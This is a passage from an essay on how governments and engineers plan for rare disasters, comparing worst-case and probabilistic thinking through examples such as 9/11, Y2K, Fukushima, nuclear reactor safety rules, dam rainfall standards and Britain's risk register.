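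The evidence that emotion makes this insensitivity worse is more mixed. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated a different experiment from Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper, one about hope instead of fear. The original 40 participants had chosen between a kiss from a favourite film star and $50. When the prize was certain, 35 per cent chose the kiss. When the chance of getting it was only 1 per cent, 70 per cent did, which suggested that the long odds mattered less for a kiss than for money. Among 7,218 new participants the figures were 51 per cent and 47 per cent, a small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat any part of the paper, including the better-known shock experiment.

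Other research also supports the theory. Researchers now call the difference between emotional and unemotional choices the "affect gap", and according to *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* they have often studied it by asking people to choose between medicines. Sunstein also cites experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues that compared nuclear waste, which provokes outrage, with radon, a natural radioactive gas that usually does not. People felt far more threatened by the waste at the same level of risk, and outrage affected their responses almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

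Nearly all of these results come from hypothetical questions, and people may take probability into account better when their own money is at stake. Sunstein noted that car prices reflect differences in the chance of a serious accident, and that risky jobs tend to pay more. No such market corrects a government when voters demand protection from a frightening but unlikely danger, and he thought the greatest harm would occur there.

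### Small risks that people treat as zero

Sunstein's essay also describes people who neglect probability by ignoring a danger altogether. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or one in four million, 90 per cent said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 50,000 trips, that risk adds up to about one in 80.

Similarly, people will pay little or nothing to insure against a risk if its probability is below some level, and far more than their expected loss if it is above that level. They buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake and let it lapse as the memory fades. They seem to classify risks as either safe or unsafe, and they can reclassify a risk even when its odds haven't changed.

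This sorting does more damage when governments do it. An individual can sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 will be harmed. Public attention is also a poor guide to which risks matter. A news database search covering the month to 4 September 2001 found 940 references to shark attacks, although there was no reliable evidence that attacks had become more common. The 9/11 attacks happened one week later, and aviation officials had considered that danger and set it aside.

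A vivid worst case can therefore correct one kind of neglect while causing another. Sunstein himself advises governments to show people the worst that could happen, and leave out the statistics, when they want people to take a real danger seriously. Clarke could accept that advice, at least for the dangers that officials in New Orleans and Fukushima had treated as safe.

The two men disagree more clearly about whether official documents should describe worst cases. American environmental rules once required agencies facing uncertainty to describe the worst case and say how probable it was. The Reagan administration dropped the requirement, and agencies now need to consider an unlikely harm only if there is real evidence for it. The Supreme Court upheld the change in 1989, in a case about a development's effect on a herd of mule deer in Washington State. Sunstein thinks the government had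 good reason to drop the rule, because the public would fixate on the worst case and overreact.

But the old rule required agencies to describe both the consequences and their likelihood, as Clarke recommends. Sunstein's objection assumes that readers would absorb the consequences and disregard the likelihood. His own students did not disregard it completely. Even those who read about the gruesome cancer offered 81 per cent more when the risk was ten times higher.

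Sunstein also makes an exception for deep uncertainty, where he considers it reasonable to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He suggests that the anthrax letters of October 2001 may have been such a case. He thought public fear was out of proportion but that officials facing an unknown chance of a major health problem were right to respond.

### Road deaths after 9/11

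The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer tried to estimate how many road deaths fear of flying caused in the United States after the September 11 attacks. Driving is more dangerous than flying the same distance. He compared fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months of the previous five years, and estimated that about 350 people had died because they or others drove instead of flying. That is more than died on the four hijacked planes. When he extended the comparison to a full year, the estimate rose to about 1,500.

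A comparison of this kind can show that more people died than usual, but not why they were on the road. Jenny Su and colleagues later found that the increase was concentrated in the north-east, near the attacks, and suggested that stress had made people drive worse. New security checks had also made short flights slower, which gave travellers a reason to drive other than fear.

Even if every extra road death happened because people avoided flying, it would be hard to say how much of that avoidance was due to probability neglect. In October 2001 nobody knew whether more hijackings were coming. Some people who drove may have overestimated the chance of another attack, and others may have had no idea what it was. The road deaths are good evidence that avoiding a dreaded risk can kill people, whatever their reasons for avoiding it.

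### Furedi's attack on Clarke

Sunstein writes about how frightened people reason. Furedi criticizes scholars and officials, including Clarke, who he thinks encourage that reasoning. He quotes Clarke's remark that risks look safe when we imagine the future in terms of probabilities, but that "horrendous scenarios appear" when we think in terms of possibilities. Furedi replies that such scenarios always appear, because anyone who asks what could possibly go wrong can answer "everything". He believes that people then start to treat what can go wrong as likely.

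Furedi also argues that possibilistic thinking turns ignorance into a reason to act. An official who knows little about a threat ordinarily tries to learn more before acting drastically, but in the attitude Furedi describes, the lack of knowledge is itself alarming and the danger seems too great to wait for evidence. He says this makes people feel helpless, because nobody can work out how to counter a threat they don't understand.

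Clarke's words give this second charge limited support. Clarke calls the precautionary principle "quintessentially worst case thinking", but in the passage Furedi quotes, Clarke says the principle is most useful for urging policy makers to think about unexpected interactions and unintended consequences. Policy makers who do so may well end up with more evidence than before.

Furedi disputes the claim that possibilistic thinking merely complements probabilistic thinking. He says that when officials use both, worst-case thinking usually prevails. His example is Tony Blair, who as British prime minister relied on expert assessments of terrorism while insisting that its risks were never fully knowable. Clarke's calls for balance don't answer this objection, because it concerns what happens when other people try to follow them. Still, worst-case thinking did not prevail at NORAD or TEPCO, and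 Furedi supports his objection mostly with quotations from politicians and campaigners. These show that alarming language was common, but not how often it decided policy.

It is also not clear that talk of worst cases makes the public panic. Clarke told the University of Chicago Press that more than five decades of disaster research had shown panic to be "so rare as to be useless as a way to describe behavior". He said that people in disasters tend to act selflessly just when one would expect them to be selfish, and that officials use the idea of panic as an excuse to hoard information and resources.

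This is a good reply to anyone who would keep worst cases from the public for fear of panic, but it doesn't refute Sunstein, because a voter can calmly demand that the government spend a fortune on a tiny risk. Research on how people behave in a burning building is weak evidence of how they fill in a survey or choose between a car and a plane. Clarke and Sunstein do disagree about disclosure. Sunstein doubts that it is worth telling people about minuscule risks if the news will only distress them. He suggests that the best way to calm an exaggerated fear may be to change the subject, but an official who had underestimated a danger could use that advice as an excuse not to discuss it.

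### Schneier's objections

At a 2010 conference, a moderator asked a panel of computer security experts for their nightmare scenarios, and they described attacks on power grids and banks. Schneier later said his was that people would keep talking about their nightmare scenarios. He objected that worst-case thinkers consider only the risks of a decision, not its benefits, and assume that anyone who proposes an action must prove disaster impossible. He also argued that worst-case thinking can support any position or its opposite, since precautions have worst cases too, and that it validates ignorance, which is also Furedi's complaint.

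The objection about proof is strong, because nobody can prove that a disaster is impossible. A regulator who demanded such proof would never approve a drug or a bridge. Schneier would instead require anyone who wants a change to justify it against the status quo. This rule supports his case against new airport searches, which he thought absurd when they kept small children off planes. But it would equally support someone who fears a new nuclear reactor, because the reactor would be the change.

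Schneier wrote in May 2010, while oil from a wrecked well was pouring into the Gulf of Mexico. One reader offered the spill as a counterexample, saying the industry had dismissed as unthinkable something that was perhaps inevitable. Another shared Clarke's doubt about probability distributions for rare events and added that inventing one can be worse than admitting ignorance, mentioning the elegant formulas that banks had used to price mortgage investments before the financial crisis. Proper risk analysis, Schneier's preferred remedy, can fail as badly as imagination when its numbers are made up.

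### The one per cent doctrine and Iraq

Schneier described worst-case thinking as imagining the worst and then acting as if it were certain. Dick Cheney reportedly recommended this when he was US vice president. Jeremy Waldron told the story in the London Review of Books in 2008, drawing on a book by the journalist Ron Suskind. Two months after 9/11, Cheney learned that a former chairman of Pakistan's atomic energy commission had met Osama bin Laden in Kandahar shortly before the attacks. When his advisers began to discuss how likely it was that the man had offered help with a nuclear weapon, Cheney replied that if there was a 1 per cent chance of this, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response."

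A 1 per cent chance of nuclear terrorism would deserve a very serious response. If the bomb would kill 500,000 people, the expected toll is 5,000, more than died on 9/11. Under Cheney's rule, officials would count the toll as 500,000, which would justify spending up to a hundred times too much to prevent the attack. They would also have no way to rank threats, since the rule treats a 1 per cent chance the same as a 50 per cent chance. Waldron describes the result as racing off in every direction at once. In 2003, for example, soldiers filled Grand Central Station partly because of suspicions that al Qaeda was hiding map coordinates in digital photographs. Those suspicions proved almost entirely unfounded.

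Waldron also applies the doctrine to the invasion of Iraq. In October 2002 President Bush said that America could not wait for final proof that Saddam Hussein was a nuclear threat, and that "we have every reason to assume the worst". The invaders found no weapons of mass destruction. The consequences Waldron lists include the deaths of tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis, a civil war, and an occupation that left the United States unable to use force against any other such threat.

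Furedi points to a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, when a reporter asked for evidence that Iraq was supplying such weapons to terrorists. Rumsfeld said that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. This is true if nobody has looked, but a search that finds nothing should lower the probability. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a country has hidden weapons, and that inspectors would find them 80 per cent of the time if they existed. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance falls to about 17 per cent. The weapons are still possible, so someone who asks only what is possible will learn nothing from the search.

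Iraq is still an uncertain example of probability neglect. Waldron says some officials wanted the war for other reasons and lied about how sure they were because they thought the weapons would persuade the public. He thinks others sincerely believed Iraq might have such weapons, and that few of them would have put the chance as low as 1 per cent. They might have said one in three or one in five. An official who believed that had a probability in mind, and may have gone wrong by overestimating it or by giving too little thought to what an invasion would do. Possibilistic thinking about the invasion itself would have required imagining the civil war.

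### The millennium bug

Furedi's other main example is the millennium bug, which never caused the disaster that people feared. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so experts warned that on 1 January 2000 these programs would behave as if it were 1900. A program that worked out the age of someone born in 1935 by subtracting 35 from 00 would get minus 35. Organisations around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the problem. A Wall Street economist warned of famine in the United States, and a Pentagon consultant said that society might collapse as it had in Rwanda. In Furedi's view, precautionary thinking made a technical fault look like an apocalypse, at enormous expense.

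Some of the people who raised the alarm stood to gain from it. Consultants sold repairs, and the information chief of the Reader's Digest Association called the hype the "biggest fraud" consultants had committed against business in years. Furedi also quotes a commentator who suspected a good deal of deception but still believed that many experienced people with no money at stake had thought the problem was real.

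Defenders of the spending can argue that little went wrong because programmers had repaired the machines. A quiet New Year's Day doesn't show whether they are right, because the day would also have been quiet if the repairs had been unnecessary. A better test would compare organisations that spent heavily with similar ones that did very little. If both came through equally well, that would suggest much of the money was wasted, though the organisations that did little might have had simpler systems or used software that a supplier had already corrected at someone else's expense.

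The bug also fits Furedi's argument less well than he suggests, because both the fault and the date were known. He presents it as a case of people acting on what they did not know, and he quotes a computer scientist who placed its full impact in "the domain of unknown unknowns". But a bank could set the clock forward on a spare machine and see whether its interest calculations still worked. Lloyd's of London refused to insure ships without a certificate that their systems could handle the new date, which an engineer could check.

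Nobody could check how thousands of small failures might combine, and the predictions of famine and social collapse came from that uncertainty. Furedi is convincing about those predictions but less so about the repairs, because he doesn't estimate how the machines would have behaved without them.

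## How to list what could go wrong

The programmers who repaired the millennium bug knew what the fault was and when it would take effect. Most planners have to identify the dangers first, and asking people to name disasters may not work well. *Extreme Events*, by Casti, Ilmola and colleagues, describes a project in which Finnish agencies and companies tried to identify rare events that could transform the world economy. Participants found this hard, especially when an event had no precedent, and most discussions soon returned to probable events and trends. The researchers eventually lowered the threshold and devoted part of their effort to "moderately extreme" events, which people could still imagine.

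Several procedures help people start a list of what could go wrong. People can imagine a worse version of a real event, or assume a failure and look for its causes.

### Making a past event worse

A downward counterfactual is a thought about how a past event could have turned out worse. In *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (2019), Gordon Woo of the catastrophe modelling company RMS turns this idea into a search procedure. Analysts pick a notable event and find a change that would have increased the loss by about 10 per cent. They then look for changes that would have increased it further, until nobody can suggest another plausible one. Woo recommends doing this in a group, with each person adding a misfortune in turn.

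Near misses are good starting points because a small change would have made them disasters. *Reimagining history* (2017), a Lloyd's report that Woo co-wrote, describes an Air Canada flight that nearly landed on a San Francisco taxiway in July 2017, where four full airliners were waiting. The pilot pulled up 30 metres above the ground. If he had waited five more seconds, he would have hit the third airliner. Because there was no collision, insurers had no claim to study. In the Insurance Business article *Lloyd’s boss backs alternative approach*, Trevor Maynard of Lloyd's says that insurers examine a severe loss much more closely than a good result, and that little compels managers to investigate a near miss.

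Lin and colleagues (2020) made the procedure stricter in *Modeling Downward Counterfactual Events*. They list ten kinds of change, including a different time or place, a second event at the same moment, and human error. Before starting, the analyst decides which changes are acceptable and when to stop searching. In the most conservative version, no change may make the event less likely, which would exclude stories like Clarke's about Karachi.

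One of their examples is a six-storey building in Singapore that collapsed at 11:25 one morning in 1986, killing 33 people. The designers had left the building's own weight out of their calculations, so it could have fallen at any hour. If it had fallen between 7 p.m. and midnight, when the restaurant was open, hundreds might have died. The researchers estimated a 25 per cent chance of a collapse at a busier time that weekend.

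A typhoon crossed the Philippines while Mount Pinatubo was erupting in 1991, and earlier researchers had suggested that its winds helped to spread the ash. Lin and colleagues simulated the same eruption happening several days earlier, without the typhoon. In the simulation, the ash at Singapore's airport was more than five times the limit for safe flying. The typhoon may have protected the city, which people discussing what could go wrong would probably not have guessed.

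Their earthquake example is weaker. They took a moderate earthquake in Malaysia and moved it towards Singapore in three steps, until it was under the city and the shaking exceeded the building standard. They treated every location as equally likely because nobody knows where such earthquakes will occur. The scenario depends mostly on that assumption, which an analyst could use to put an earthquake under almost any city.

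Searching in small steps can also hide sudden jumps in the damage. An earthquake in California in 1971 killed 64 people and damaged a dam whose reservoir was about half full. A year earlier the reservoir had been nearly full, and a collapse then could have killed between 71,600 and 123,400 people, according to a study that Lin and colleagues cite. Changing only the date of the earthquake could therefore have raised the toll more than a thousandfold. An analyst looking for an outcome 10 per cent worse might never consider the water level.

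Woo argues that his method could have led analysts to anticipate 9/11. He begins with an EgyptAir pilot who deliberately crashed an airliner into the Atlantic after leaving New York in October 1999. He then imagines the plane coming down near the coast, then on Queens, and finally the pilot turning back and hitting a Manhattan skyscraper. Each step is reasonable, but Woo already knew what outcome he was working toward. With ten kinds of change to choose from at each step, even three steps allow 1,000 sequences, and an analyst in 1999 could not have known which one mattered.

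The method also needs an event to start from, so it is little help with a danger that has never come close to happening. In slides for the Casualty Actuarial Society (2018), Woo himself asked how complete a set of extreme events built from past ones would be, and nobody has a way to measure that.

### Starting from the failure

Banks use a method called reverse stress testing. In an ordinary stress test, a bank assumes a bad event, such as a deep recession, and calculates whether it would survive. In a reverse test, managers assume that the bank has failed and look for events that could have caused the failure. British regulators began to require reverse tests after the 2008 financial crisis.

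Suppose a bank has lent £100 billion and can lose £5 billion before it fails. If it loses 40 per cent of the value of each loan that defaults, it will fail when 12.5 per cent of its loans default. The managers can then ask what would stop one borrower in eight from paying. They should also look for causes other than bad loans, such as depositors withdrawing their money in a single weekend. Nobody can end the discussion by calling the failure unlikely, because the exercise assumes it. But the results depend on how the managers define failure, and they may be more willing to list causes outside the bank than their own bad decisions.

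A premortem applies the same idea to a single plan. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised it, asks a team to imagine that its plan has failed badly. Each member writes down reasons for the failure before anyone speaks, and the group then collects them. People with doubts can raise them without seeming disloyal, because everyone has been told to find faults. The team can still list only what its members know or can guess.

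A red team is a group that tries to defeat a plan or break into a system as an enemy would. The method suits dangers that involve an intelligent opponent, who will look for weak points. The White House's Learjet exercise in 1998 worked in a similar way. A red team can go wrong by misjudging what the enemy wants. A team that shared the aviation analysts' belief that hijackers always want to bargain would not have planned a suicide attack.

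Engineers also search for common causes, which are single events that disable several safeguards at once. Suppose a hospital has two generators in the same room, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to start. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the room is flooded when the generators are needed, the chance of losing both is about eleven times as high. Adding a third generator to that room would lower the chance of losing all backup power only slightly, because a flood would disable it too.

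To find common causes, someone has to list what the safeguards share, such as a room, a fuel tank, a supplier or a maintenance crew. These are easy to miss. Bellevue Hospital in New York had generators on the thirteenth floor, but in 2012 Hurricane Sandy flooded the basement pumps that supplied their fuel. Shared causes that involve people are even harder to find in records. *Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades* points out that there are no databases of natural hazards that combined with human factors.

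### One hospital, two lists

An invented example shows how much the starting point matters. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, a hospital loses mains power for forty minutes. One of its two generators fails to start, but the other keeps the essential wards running and nobody is hurt. One group of planners starts from this near miss and imagines how it could have been worse. A second group starts by assuming that the intensive care ward has no electricity, then works back to the possible causes.

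| Making the near miss worse | Working back from a ward without power |
|---|---|
| The power fails on a weekday morning, during surgery | A burst pipe floods the room through which all the electricity passes |
| The second generator also fails | Firefighters cut off the building's power because of smoke in a cable duct |
| The power stays off for four days and the fuel runs out | A bad fuel delivery stops both generators during a power cut |
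| The whole city loses power, so no other hospital can take patients | A technician leaves a switch in the wrong position, so the generators run but the ward gets nothing |

Everything in the first list begins with a mains failure, because the near miss did. The first two items in the second list can happen while the mains supply is working. But the second group has not thought about the time of day, the length of the power cut or the state of other hospitals, which determine how many patients would die. The first list would help the hospital decide how much fuel to store, and the second which rooms to keep dry.

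The second group would also have written a different list if it had assumed a different failure. If it had started with a hospital that cannot treat its patients, it might have thought of causes that don't involve a power cut, such as criminals locking the medical records, a contaminated water supply, or an epidemic among the nurses.

### Whether the methods work

There is little evidence that any of these methods produces better lists. Premortems have the most experimental support, but it is often overstated. Klein wrote in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The 1989 study he cited, by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, found that people explained an event more fully when they were told it had certainly happened, but it did not test whether their explanations were correct. In a 2010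 experiment, Klein and two colleagues found that a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan more than other ways of criticising it did. That may be useful if the plan is bad, but it doesn't show that premortems produce better lists.

Downward counterfactuals have been demonstrated but not tested in controlled trials. In August 2019, 28 people from six countries met in Singapore for what Woo calls the first group exercise of this kind. For one event they discussed, a 2016 earthquake in Ecuador, their two main suggestions were that bridges might have failed and that the government might not have called in the army. Both are sensible, but no second group considered the same earthquake without the method, so nobody can tell whether it helped.

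In *Reimagining the History of Extreme Events*, Woo describes a later exercise in which researchers at Cambridge imagined the great Mediterranean earthquake of the year 365 happening today. In March 2021, 22 participants in five groups proposed 153 ways to make it worse, most of them social or political. One recurring idea was damage to the Suez Canal. The day after the exercise, a container ship ran aground and blocked the canal. The cause wasn't a tsunami, but anyone who had thought through the loss of the canal would still have been better prepared for it.

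Computer simulation has produced firmer numbers. After record winter rain flooded south-east England in 2013–14, researchers used a climate model to generate many alternative versions of the weather between 1981 and 2015. Woo reports that they found a 7 per cent chance, in any winter, that at least one month will break the rainfall record. A planner who relied only on past observations would have missed this. But the researchers ran the simulation after the flood, and the approach requires a good physical model, which exists for rain but not for hijackers or bank runs.

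There appears to be no comparable evidence that reverse stress tests or red teams produce better lists than an ordinary discussion. A fair test would give similar groups the same information about an organisation, have each use a different method, and see which group had listed the failures that later occurred. This could take a very long time for rare disasters. Researchers could shorten the wait by giving the groups old records that leave out what happened next, provided the participants did not already know.

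### How lists go wrong

People tend to list disasters that resemble the most recent one. In the middle of the Covid pandemic, the Cambridge participants drew heavily on recent disasters and current issues. The House committee on Katrina asked, "Why do we continually seem one disaster behind?" Starting from a past event makes this worse if everyone picks the same famous event. Planners can reduce the problem by also using old events, near misses and accidents in other industries.

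Detail can also make a list look complete when it isn't. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. They estimated that about 8 per cent of failures would have a cause the diagram left out. The researchers then removed three branches, to which this group had assigned 39 per cent of failures, and showed the shortened diagram to a second group. The second group should have put the missing causes at about 47 per cent, but they said 14 per cent.

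A vivid story can have a similar effect. In *Inconceivable! Possibilistic thinking and the sociocognitive underpinnings of entrepreneurial responses*, Grimes and Vogus (2021) recommend possibilistic thinking to entrepreneurs but concede that the images it creates can trigger the availability heuristic. A planning team that has spent a day on one cyberattack may feel that it has covered cyberattacks in general.

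The hardest omissions to correct are the ones people make deliberately. A hospital manager may be willing to discuss a hurricane but not whether the maintenance department has been falsifying generator tests. A red team that reports to the person whose work it is testing faces the same pressure to leave things out. Anonymous suggestions and outside reviewers can help, but managers who don't want to hear about a danger can still ignore them, as TEPCO's managers did with their own engineers' tsunami calculation.

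### Routine imagination or readiness for surprise

The 9/11 Commission recommended "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination", because the country could not rely on some expert happening to think of the right attack. The methods above are routines that a civil servant can follow without much imagination. A routine also makes it someone's job to ask what could go wrong, which matters when nobody gains by asking. The danger is that staff will list the same disasters every year.

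In *A New Cosmology of Risks and Crises*, the French crisis researcher Lagadec rejects the aim of avoiding surprise and adopts the political scientist Todd LaPorte's advice to "prepare to be surprised". He thinks modern crises spread too fast and through too many connected systems for anyone to script them in advance. In an earlier draft, Lagadec (2008) criticised drills that start from lists of risks and plans and then measure how closely staff followed the plans. Staff who train this way may learn to look for the listed crisis that most resembles the real one.

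Lagadec's alternative is a "rapid reflection force", a small group that is separate from the people running the response and questions what they are doing. The French electricity company EDF set one up. Its members ask what the problem really is, which mistakes would be worst, who needs to be involved, and what one or two actions could change the situation. Lagadec says experience has shown that these groups are crucial, but he helped develop the idea and gives no measure of their results.

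Lagadec is right that no list will be complete, and people who have practised only the listed disasters may handle a new one badly. But he overstates how often the surprise was unavoidable. One of his examples is the European heat wave of August 2003, which killed about 70,000 people while officials dismissed it as ordinary summer heat. Hot summers were familiar, and a planner who had asked how a past one could have been worse might have thought of elderly people alone in top-floor flats.

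A reflection group also starts work when the crisis begins, which is too late for some measures. At a flooded hospital, its members could quickly decide which patients to move first, but they could not move the fuel pumps out of the basement, because that takes building work that someone has to plan before the flood.

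## Limits that engineers and governments set on the worst case

A group that lists worst cases can always add one more misfortune. The hospital in the earlier example could lose power for four days or for forty, during an epidemic and a heat wave. Planners cannot work out how much fuel to store until someone decides where to stop. A stopping rule is a standard for deciding which conceivable disasters to prepare for.

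Nuclear engineers, dam designers and British civil servants have used written rules for decades to limit how extreme a worst case they consider. The rules use words such as "credible", "possible" and "reasonable". Applying these words has in practice depended on somebody's opinion of what is likely, although they seem to describe what can happen.

### The maximum credible accident

In 1955 Jean Bourgeois, the head of France's reactor safety committee, told a conference in Geneva that multiplying probability by damage did not work for nuclear accidents. The probability was extremely low and the possible damage extremely high, so their product approached "the undetermined form 0 X ∞". Neither number was really zero or infinite, but few reactors had run for long, so nobody could measure the probability, and different guesses gave enormously different expected losses.

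American regulators first relied on distance to protect the public, as Goumri recounts in *Making the accident hypothetical*. In 1950 a safety committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) assumed that a reactor without any containment had released a huge amount of radioactivity, and calculated how far away people would have to live. Because the committee assumed that the accident had happened, it did not have to estimate the chance of one. Its formula was R = 0.01√P, where R is the distance in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A reactor producing 500,000 kilowatts needed about 7 miles, and one four times as powerful needed 14.

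The rule did not last, because electricity companies wanted plants near their customers. In the mid-1950s the AEC's advisers accepted reactors at Shippingport in Pennsylvania and Indian Point in New York that were closer to towns than the formula allowed, reasoning that a strong building around the reactor would hold the radioactivity in. In 1961 the AEC issued formal guidelines, under which a designer had to describe the plant's "maximum credible accident" and show that nobody outside the site would receive more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid. People receive about 0.12 rem a year from natural sources. Engineers later called the maximum credible accident the design-basis accident, meaning the one a plant must be able to withstand.

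Regulators judged whether an accident was credible largely by counting failures. David Okrent, a physicist on the AEC's advisory committee, explained that an accident was generally considered credible if a single equipment failure or mistake could cause it. One suggestion was to treat accidents as incredible if they required more than three or four independent failures. Counting failures estimates probability without writing down a number. If each failure has a 1 in 100 chance, four independent failures have a 1 in 100 million chance of happening together. The estimate is far too low when the failures share a cause, as they did when one wave flooded the Fukushima plant. Clifford Beck, who led the work on the guidelines, admitted in 1959 that it was "inherently impossible to give an objective definition" of a credible accident.

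The guidelines also relied on the containment building. Experiments in Idaho during the 1960s indicated that zirconium, the metal around the fuel, could react with water and produce so much heat that the core would melt and no building could contain it. Later tests showed that the emergency cooling was less reliable than designers had assumed. The plant could therefore survive the official worst accident only if its main safeguards worked.

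At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. No single failure was remarkable, but together they took the plant well beyond its design basis. The containment building held nearly all the radioactivity, so the engineers' confidence in it was justified in this case.

### From a worst accident to a calculated one

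The AEC had also asked what would happen if containment failed. In 1957 it published a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory, usually known as WASH-740. The researchers imagined a 500,000-kilowatt reactor, 30 miles from a city of a million people, that released half of its radioactive fission products. In the worst conditions they considered, the accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage. Congress used the study when it passed the Price-Anderson Act that year, which limited compensation for any one accident to $560 million, or 8 per cent of that damage.

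WASH-740 is an early official example of possibilistic thinking, since it worked out the consequences of a major reactor accident without first establishing the odds. It still said that such an accident was very unlikely. Some of the experts consulted refused to say how unlikely, because they thought a number would be meaningless. Others guessed between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion a year for each large reactor. For 100 reactors running for 40 years, those guesses imply a chance of a major accident between about 4 per cent and 0.0004 per cent.

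When researchers repeated the study in the mid-1960s for larger reactors, their worst-case estimate rose to as many as 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not release those results until 1973.

Two years later, a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen published the *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400, which estimated the probability of each size of accident. The team drew event trees, each of which begins with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at every safety system according to whether the system works. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100, and the containment fails 1 time in 10. The chance of all three in a given year is 1 in a million.

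The team studied two American reactors and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Most meltdowns would kill few people or none. The worst accident it considered would kill about 3,300 people soon afterwards, and had a probability of about 1 in a billion per year for each reactor. The death toll was almost the same as in WASH-740, but readers could now see how rare the team thought such an accident was.

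The summary of WASH-1400 said that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. The physicist Häfele (1973), in *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges*, had defended comparisons of this kind. He argued that no absolute figure can show how much risk is acceptable, so people should compare a new risk with existing natural risks. His example was routine radiation from a nuclear plant, which regulators wanted to keep below 5 millirem a year when the natural average was 120. Instruments can measure both of those doses, but nobody had measured the risk of a meltdown, so the comparison with meteorites depended on the accuracy of the event trees used to estimate that risk.

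A 1978 review found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated its uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Rasmussen's rate implied less than one meltdown in that time, but there had been five, including three at Fukushima. The comparison is rough, because the three Fukushima meltdowns had one cause and Chernobyl, one of the other two, had a very different design. Even if Fukushima counts as one meltdown, the record looks worse than the estimate.

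### The most rain that can fall

Dam designers seem to have a firmer limit because theirs is supposed to come from physics. The probable maximum precipitation (PMP) is the greatest depth of rain that a storm could drop on an area in a given time. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) describes it as the "most unlikely but possible" rainfall. American engineers have used it for more than 75 years to design nuclear plants and dams whose failure would probably kill people. The country has more than 16,000 such dams.

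Meteorologists traditionally calculate the PMP by taking the largest storms on record and estimating how much rain each would have produced if the air had been as moist as it ever gets in that region. If a storm dropped 20 inches of rain from air that held 2 inches of water, and the air there can hold 2.6 inches, they raise the total to 26 inches. They then suppose each storm had struck other places with a similar climate, and take the largest total for each place. Hydrologists work out how much of that rain would run into the reservoir, which gives the probable maximum flood, and engineers build a spillway large enough to carry it. The procedure resembles Woo's method of making a past event worse, but it has written limits on what an analyst may change.

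Estimates of probable maximum precipitation are not true physical limits, and real storms have exceeded some of the published figures. Meteorologists can start only from measured storms, and adding moisture is just one way to make a storm worse. Warmer air also holds more water, about 7 per cent more for each degree Celsius, so a limit calculated from the last century's climate may be too low for this century.

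The National Academies nevertheless consider the PMP a successful standard, because dams built to it have very rarely failed in a flood larger than they were designed for. This record covers thousands of dams over several decades, so it is better evidence than the forty years of successful operation that the nuclear industry cited. *Expert Panel Recommends Major Update for Key Rainfall Metric* reports that more than 50 dams burst in South Carolina in 2015 after over 41 centimetres of rain fell in six hours. Those failures do not show that the PMP was too low, because regulators generally let owners build smaller and less dangerous dams for lesser storms.

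In 2024 the Academies' committee recommended giving up the idea of an upper bound. It would define the PMP as a depth of rain with an extremely low probability of being exceeded in any year, for a stated period of climate. Rainfall records are too short to estimate such a low probability directly. According to a report for the NRC, the federal government publishes estimates for storms as rare as 1 in 1,000 years, but dams and nuclear sites often need estimates for rarer storms. The committee wants scientists to produce those estimates with computer models of the atmosphere, much as researchers simulated England's winter rain.

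Someone will still have to decide how low a probability is low enough. If each dam had a 1 in a million chance per year of a storm exceeding the limit, this would happen at one of 16,000 dams about every 60 years on average. At 1 in 100,000, it would happen about every six years. The old definition also required this choice, but meteorologists made it implicitly when they decided which storms to move and how much moisture to add. The Army Corps, by contrast, had openly preferred a "characteristic" hurricane to a merely "possible" one for the New Orleans levees.

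Planning for the heaviest possible rainfall also doesn't protect people from a badly built dam. In February 2017 the main spillway at Oroville Dam in California broke apart while carrying far less water than it was designed to carry, and officials told about 188,000 people to leave.

### Britain's reasonable worst case

The British government has to plan for floods, terrorist attacks, power cuts and epidemics together, so it can't base its worst case on the physics of any one hazard. It uses the reasonable worst-case scenario, which it defines in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) as the worst plausible version of a risk, "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". The *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July, is the public version of a classified assessment and contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios.

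The department responsible for a risk writes the scenario with the help of experts. Officials score the harm from 1 to 5 and estimate how likely the scenario is. They look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but only two years ahead for attacks, because those threats change faster. The likelihood bands range from below 0.2 per cent to above 25 per cent.

Officials have also used a minimum likelihood to decide which risks to include. In 2014 and 2016 they left out anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*. In 2019 the minimum was 1 in 100,000 over one to two years. These thresholds are very low, but they ignore the size of the loss. They would have excluded a disaster with a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of killing ten million people, which has an expected toll of 50 deaths a year. Yet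 they would have included an outbreak that killed 200 people once every 20 years, even though its expected toll is only 10 deaths a year.

### The pandemic that was not on the list

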